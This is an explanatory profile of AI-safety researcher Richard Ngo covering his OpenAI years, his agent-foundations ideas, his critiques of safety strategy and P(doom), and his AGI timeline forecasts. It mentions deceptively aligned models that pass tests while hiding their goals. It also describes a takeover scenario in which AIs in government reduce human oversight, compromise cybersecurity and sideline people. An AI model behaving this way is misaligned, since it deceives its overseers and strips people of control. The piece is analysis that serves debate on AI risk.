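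Other evidence is more reassuring. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' specifications, but the improvement hasn't kept pace with the rising stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. This evidence is hard to weigh against the 2022 paper, because deceptively aligned models would also do well on tests. Good scores are therefore less reassuring, but the hypothesis of deceptive alignment is also hard to refute without a way to see a model's goals.

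### The OpenAI years and the resignation

At OpenAI, Ngo worked on the governance team and forecast the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Sam Altman met him regularly and gave him a lot of freedom. In *What just happened?*, his 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, Ngo wrote that he joined in large part for prestige and closeness to power. He also found that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the field's reluctance to challenge AGI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He was horrified at "how sycophantic my past self was".

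Ngo recalled Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would make AGI safer by avoiding an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make later progress dangerously sudden. Ngo accepted this argument until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motivations.

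Steve Hsu, who has known Altman for years, defended him on Manifold as "a pretty straight talker" and said that even altruistic leaders sometimes have to be Machiavellian. Ngo somewhat agreed, but thought that people trying to gain so much power should meet higher standards than ordinary chief executives.

Ngo announced his resignation from OpenAI on 13 November 2024. He wrote that there was no single main reason, but mentioned unanswered questions about the previous twelve months and the difficulty of contributing to making AGI "go well". He gave no new estimate of the risk, so we can't tell from the message whether his estimate had changed. He has worked independently since. In 2026 the research organisation Resolution offered him a job but withdrew the offer over his political statements.

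### Intelligent agents as coalitions

Ngo's research since then is motivated by his dissatisfaction with the arguments for AI risk. He said on Manifold that Yudkowsky's core argument, that people should be extremely careful about building something smarter than themselves, is very solid. He considers it strong enough to justify spending his career on the problem, but not detailed enough to support much more than that. He thinks that if researchers could prove things about which goals an AI will have and why they are dangerous, they would be most of the way to solving the problem. He therefore works on agent foundations, which seeks the theoretical principles behind intelligent behaviour.

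His main idea is that every intelligent agent is in some sense a group. He thinks of himself as a coalition of subagents that model different parts of the world, have different goals and form alliances. This view helps him explain why he procrastinates instead of going to bed. He hopes the same theory will eventually cover people, institutions and AI systems, and that researchers will be able to use it to work out what to look for inside neural networks.

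A simple example shows where expected utility theory falls short here. Suppose one subagent wants sleep and another wants to keep reading, and their utility functions are u₁ and u₂. If their influence is fixed, the person maximises

w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂,

where w is the influence of the subagent that wants sleep. This is an ordinary utility function, and the standard theory works. But suppose w falls during the evening. At nine the person sets an alarm for bedtime, and at eleven they switch it off and go on reading. If they have learned nothing new in between, no fixed value of w explains both choices. Expected utility theory classes the reversal as irrational, but it has no account of how w changes.

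Ngo thinks game theory has a similar gap. It usually takes the players' preferences as given, whereas he wants to explain "malleable utility functions" and the commitments that hold subagents together. The alarm is a small example of such a commitment failing. He has also sketched a toy model, based heavily on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, in which traders inside an agent bet on beliefs, bid for control of its actions and vote on its values. Traders that predict or act well earn money, which gives them more say over the values. If something like this happens in AI systems, their values will drift towards those of their most competent parts.

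A defender of the standard theory could reply that economists can model changing preferences, and that an agent that keeps reversing itself wastes resources and so has a reason to stop. Ngo's approach will have to predict something that the standard theory doesn't. Ngo says he doesn't yet have a good theoretical model of group rationality.

His best example of a prediction comes from politics, where groups in conflict often polarise. They may start with moderately similar interests and end up opposing things just because the other side wants them. Ngo sees a parallel in the Waluigi effect, named after Nintendo's evil counterpart to Luigi, in which training a model to pursue one set of values can make the opposite set easier to evoke. He thinks a model contains several personas that compete for control, and that strengthening one may define its rival more sharply.

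He calls this "a loose analogy right now". A simpler explanation is that a model has to represent rudeness to learn to avoid it, and a prompt can then activate that representation without any internal conflict. If Ngo is right, the effect should depend on how much the personas conflict, not only on how well the model understands the opposite values.

### His criticisms of safety strategy

Ngo's sharpest criticism is that the people most worried about AGI helped build it. He told Manifold that each new AGI company took AGI and safety more seriously than the one before, and that taking AGI seriously also made each company better at advancing the technology. OpenAI spent more on safety per person than DeepMind, and Anthropic spent more than OpenAI.

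*What just happened?* describes how safety researchers developed RLHF, which OpenAI used to make language models follow instructions. Several of them worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. By Ngo's account, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he started work on its first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

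The best reply is that this would have happened anyway, and perhaps more suddenly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have hidden what models could do and made later change faster and more abrupt.

Ngo answers that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. He adds that the rivals who would supposedly have done the same work anyway were often safety researchers making the same excuse. He has shown that safety researchers contributed a lot, but not how much later the same systems would have arrived without them. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He argues more firmly that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their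 stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization", can't be trusted with great power.

He also thinks safety advocates were wrong to stress bioweapons on the grounds that outsiders can easily understand the danger. He said on Manifold that fear of terrorists with bioweapons is a reason to consolidate power, but that a misaligned AI would then find all the power in one place. He has a similar worry about pausing AI development, which he thinks "sounds good" if someone can design a mechanism that handles so much power without being easy to corrupt.

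But many defences against bioweapons don't concentrate power. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and hospitals can prepare for outbreaks, without giving anyone much control over AI. Bioweapons are also dangerous whether or not they are a good way to introduce people to the idea of AI takeover. Ngo's objection is strongest against measures that restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments.

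Ngo's view on automating alignment research has changed the most. In 2020 and 2021, he hoped AIs would do much of this research. In 2022, he and his colleagues still wrote that better human oversight might let people use early AGIs to align more advanced ones. Four years later, in *What just happened?*, he argued that making a model better at alignment research is "extremely similar" to making it better at capabilities research. He expects such work to speed up AIs' improvement of other AIs much more than its supporters think. He finds it easy to imagine that an earlier project to automate alignment would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

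Supporters of automating safety research can reply that companies will automate capabilities research anyway, and that safety researchers will fall further behind if they don't do the same. This is a serious argument wherever the two kinds of research need different skills. Ngo compares this reasoning to investing in a bubble and planning to sell just before the crash, when everyone else has the same plan and each new investor makes the bubble bigger. He wants researchers to choose as if they were also deciding for many others, which would rule out some projects that look useful only if few people copy them. He still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important, but he has given up on "alignment research" as a cause to rally people around.

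## Risk probabilities, timelines and his objection to P(doom)

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People often state one without saying what would count as doom. Ngo's own P(doom) is hard to find. He put no figure on the risk in his 2020 report. That year, researchers and forecasters posted their probabilities of catastrophe and dates for AGI in several public threads, but none of those forecasts is clearly his.

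In March 2022, Ngo told AXRP that about 50% of his concern about existential risk from AI was about alignment. Another 25% was about failures of governance related to alignment, and 25% was about misuse or conflicts that a major technological change might set off. These percentages are shares of his concern, so they don't give his P(doom). Someone who put the total risk at 2% could divide it the same way as someone who put it at 60%.

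On Manifold in 2026, he mentioned an "80% chance that things are gonna be weird" as an example of how to explain AI to people outside the field. Weird futures include very good ones. (A little earlier, the transcript has him saying "8%" for much the same thing, which is probably an error.) The figures from 2022 and 2026 measure different things, so they can't show whether he now thinks catastrophe is more or less likely.

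### His case against the number

When Steve Hsu asked about P(doom) on Manifold, Ngo called it "pretty ill-defined" and said the same of timelines to AGI. Someone in 1500 who tried to predict the date of the industrial revolution wouldn't have known what they were predicting. If doom means losing most of the resources humanity could have had, it includes a future that most people might be fine with, in which people live happily in the solar system but never reach other galaxies. If doom means everyone dying, we have to decide whether someone who uploads their mind to a computer has died. Paul Christiano pointed out in *My views on “doom”* (2023) that there are many versions of the question.

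The choice of definition can matter a lot. The table below sorts 100 equally likely futures, which are invented and are not anyone's forecast.

| Invented future | Number out of 100 | Extinction? | Loss of most potential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AIs let people live but permanently hold all the power | 15 | No | Yes |
| People live well in the solar system but can never go further | 20 | No | Yes |
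| Everyone chooses to upload their mind, and the uploads settle the galaxies | 5 | Only if uploading counts as dying | No |
| People flourish and keep their options open | 50 | No | No |

Someone who believed in exactly this mix could give a P(doom) of 10%, 15% or 45%, or 25% if they didn't count staying in the solar system as doom.

A careful forecaster can avoid this by listing the futures that count as doom, but Ngo thinks there is a deeper problem. He doesn't expect biological humans to stay in charge forever, even if everything goes well, so we would need to know what separates a good successor from a catastrophe. In his view, if we understood doom well enough to give it a probability, we would be about halfway to preventing it. This seems too strong, because people can sometimes predict a disaster without understanding it. People in a medieval town who heard about plague next door could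 expect many deaths without knowing the cause. However, they could base their prediction on what had happened to their neighbours, and nobody has seen an AI takeover.

Ngo also thinks people mostly state their P(doom) and timelines to recruit others, and he called both "coalitional political strategies". He would rather find people who hear about a research direction and become curious enough to pursue it. He said that people worried about AI, including himself, are tempted to pass the problem to someone more competent, such as a famous researcher or the government. He may be right about how people use P(doom) and timelines, but estimates that help with recruiting can also be accurate.

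Yudkowsky dislikes P(doom) too, although he expects disaster, so disliking the number doesn't make someone an optimist.

Ngo conceded that a single number has a couple of uses. People who defend P(doom) compare it to asking whether a country will win a war or whether a new virus will overwhelm hospitals. In each case, the answer depends on what people do, but they still need a rough estimate to decide how much to do.

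Numbers also help others check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 53% chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if alignment researchers kept working, and 93% if they all stopped. A reader noticed that this left only a 7% chance of avoiding catastrophe without those researchers, and asked why nobody else would solve the problem. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made the estimates quickly. After thinking about it, he stood by the 7%, because he expected everyone else to put in less effort and take the problem less seriously. He was less sure about the 53%, which he thought might be too optimistic. They would have taken much longer to find this disagreement if he had only said that the risk was serious.

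### Why this isn't optimism

Ngo worried that his doubts about P(doom) would make listeners think that nobody knows anything and there is no need to worry. He rejected that inference because, for example, not knowing what intelligence is doesn't stop companies from building it.

Ngo finds Yudkowsky's core argument compelling but too abstract to support near-certainty. He told Manifold that he has much more sympathy for Yudkowsky than for people who fear that caution will delay a utopia. He complained that critics keep retreating, first saying that AI smarter than people will never happen and then that the AIs seem nice for now. When an interviewer asked why Yudkowsky is so sure, Ngo suggested a selection effect, since others would have talked a less confident person out of his view long ago.

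He also thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on Bayesian reasoning, which means giving each hypothesis a probability and updating it as evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ after seeing evidence E is

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ).

In practice, the sum covers only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. If the true one is missing, new evidence only shifts probability among the false ones. Ngo thinks that coming up with hypotheses is the hard part, and that nobody has thought of the most interesting ones about AI yet. A Bayesian could set aside some probability for "something else", but it is hard to judge how well the evidence fits a hypothesis that nobody has described. This is a good reason to distrust a P(doom) close to either zero or 100%.

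Hsu suggested a milder version of the argument, in which AI will probably go well but adds a "tail risk", a small chance of disaster, as nuclear weapons did. Ngo didn't accept this because it assumes the world will carry on as normal unless something strange happens. He thinks AGI, and especially superintelligence, would almost certainly make the world strange in many ways. He would rather ask about "P(normal)", the chance that the world changes less in the next few decades than it did in the last century.

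The choice of question affects what people do. Adding a few safeguards makes sense if the world will stay normal apart from one small risk. But if almost everything will change, people need to consider more fundamental measures, and a small chance of one particular disaster may not be the first priority.

P(normal) isn't easy to define either. Ngo said the changes might mainly affect the centres of power. Most people might go on living much as they do now, but with less influence and with jobs that hardly matter to the world economy. It isn't obvious whether that future would count as normal.

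An interviewer suggested that Ngo was fairly optimistic and didn't expect extreme outcomes, such as the death of most or all humans. Ngo answered that he thinks such outcomes are plausible. He sometimes wonders whether he should sound more pessimistic to get his views across, but he is "just a fairly happy guy". In 2022 he had told AXRP that people should fear power-seeking AIs about as much as gorillas should have feared humans taking over the world. Humans might have been kind to gorillas, but the gorillas had no strong reason to expect it.

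He is also open to a well-designed pause in AI development, though he focuses on less blunt measures. He expects people to become increasingly frightened of AI, but he is unsure how they will use the political will this creates.

### A takeover that starts with domestic politics

When an interviewer on Manifold asked for his most plausible doom scenario, Ngo described one that begins with a political conflict inside the United States or China. The conflict would probably be between Republicans and Democrats in the United States, or between the Communist Party elite and everyone else in China. To resolve it, people increasingly use AIs in government and give them more power. These AIs can act on their own for long periods and are better than any human at skills such as persuasion and hacking.

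The AIs gradually gain control of most important policies. They reduce human oversight, compromise cybersecurity and win over the officials around them. Government decisions push people out of the economy, while copies of the AIs take over other institutions. There may be no particular moment when humanity loses control.

Ngo thinks the AIs could be anything from actively sadistic to very nice but unwilling to trust humans with power. They might repress people as a dictator would, or force them to do the jobs that AIs can't yet do. They might kill many people, or leave people alive but without much power. In 2022 he had said on AXRP that if AGI gains power over everyone, "we've screwed up", whatever happens next. By that standard all of these outcomes would be catastrophes, but most wouldn't count as extinction.

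He focuses on conflict within countries because he doesn't think American and Chinese interests clash very deeply. The two countries aren't fighting over the same population, for instance. He still thinks they could race each other into catastrophe, especially if both expect superintelligence to be decisive very quickly.

The scenario is easier to believe than one in which a single AI escapes from a laboratory and defeats the world's armies. But Ngo doesn't say what the losing side would do. Opposition politicians and journalists would have a strong motive to expose an AI that was secretly running policy for their rivals. The scenario seems most likely if both sides depend on the same few AI systems, so that neither wants to investigate them closely.

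### Timelines and t-AGI

In 2022 Ngo told AXRP that he had no strong view on when AGI would arrive. He largely deferred to Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and remembered her median date as around 2045 or 2050. This was close to the June 2047 median of the combined forecast in *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* (2020). Individual forecasts in that thread varied widely. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving before 2030, while another participant gave it 5%.

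Ngo thought history supported both short and long AI timelines. He said that about two years before the Wright brothers built a working aeroplane, they thought one was 50 years away. But people had also expected far more from rockets and nuclear power than they got.

He was already thinking about progress without relying on a single date for AGI, and in 2023 he published a post on this, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. In it, he calls an AI a "t-AGI" if it matches humans on tasks that take a human time t. For example, a one-minute AGI can do what people do in a minute, and a one-month AGI what they do in a month.

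In an early version of this idea from 2022, he predicted that AIs would outperform people at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could do strategically vital work that takes six months or a year. His examples of such work were long-term research and starting a company. He also guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about equally difficult. If he is right, getting from a working day to a working year should be about as hard as getting from two minutes to a working day, since both are roughly 250-fold increases.

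The order he predicted has held up well in programming. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Ngo still considers running a company much harder for them. But a single value of t doesn't capture how uneven AI's abilities are. In 2026 AI was proving famous mathematical conjectures, while some researchers still found it strangely bad at running a business or writing a novel.

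Ngo told Manifold that GPT-4 and the first reasoning models had made him expect things to be "pretty crazy within a decade". By early 2026 he thought autonomy and robustness were taking longer than people had expected. An AI that runs a company, for example, has to make good decisions for months while very intelligent people try to scam it. He expected t, the length of the tasks on which AIs can beat most human experts, to keep rising gradually over the next 10 to 15 years. He wouldn't be surprised if larger models suddenly became robust, but he saw no particular reason to expect it from the next tenfold increase in computing power.

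### No superintelligence within eight years

In autumn 2026 Ngo predicted that, without an extensive pause, there would be no superintelligence within the next eight years (by late 2034). He gave no probability. He also predicted that AI would advance so fast that people who expected superintelligence sooner would seem to have been right. The no-pause condition matters mainly for this second prediction, since a pause would only delay superintelligence.

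He compared the situation to about eight years earlier, when Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and a few others predicted that AGI would probably exist by now. They were closer to right about the speed of progress than almost anyone had expected. But Ngo said AGI still hadn't arrived, even in the weak sense of a reliable drop-in replacement for typical white-collar workers.

Ngo made this forecast in the same year that he called timelines ill-defined and political, which is a little odd. But he was also arguing that people don't know what they are timing. AI has improved much faster than expected at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and many people take this as a sign that superintelligence is near. Ngo thinks it also shows that AI's abilities are more uneven than any leader in AI safety expected, and that those leaders' picture of AGI may be confused.

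One critic replied that a forecaster who gives something a 50% chance isn't badly wrong when it doesn't happen. Suppose one person had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026 and another had given it 10%. Their chances of it not arriving were 50% and 90%, so its absence favours the second person by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence. Another reader asked whether Amodei and Leike had called AGI certain or only quite plausible.

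The first critic also wondered whether the disagreement was partly about words, since an AI could be worse than people at a few things, such as knowing what it is like to be human, and still have overtaken us in every way that matters. Ngo answered that he didn't mean exceptions like that. He imagines dramatic changes, especially in the physical world, that still fall short of superintelligence. For example, he wants people to think through how AI would become able to remove a mountain within a week, without assuming that self-improvement will solve every problem.

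Other replies concerned how soon AI could take over AI research. One researcher had moved their estimate from 2035 to 2031, mainly because AI now wrote almost all of their code. Another said researchers need to give a model less and less instruction to get better work than they would produce alone. A sceptic objected that "coding automation" covers many kinds of work, and that how much it speeds up research depends on which kind is automated.

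Someone else doubted that progress could seem to keep accelerating for another decade without superintelligence, because trends such as AI companies' revenue growth would have to slow. Revenue that tripled every year would be 6,561 times as large after eight years.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects superintelligence much sooner than Ngo does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If that effect keeps growing, eight years leaves time for a great deal of progress, and Ngo's later forecast depends on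 the problems with robustness and the physical world being hard enough to hold AI back.

By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether AI has overtaken top experts. If it has, Ngo's forecast will be very hard to defend. If it hasn't, that will be evidence for his forecast over the AI Futures Project's by a factor of less than 3, because the project gives that outcome a probability of at least 35%.
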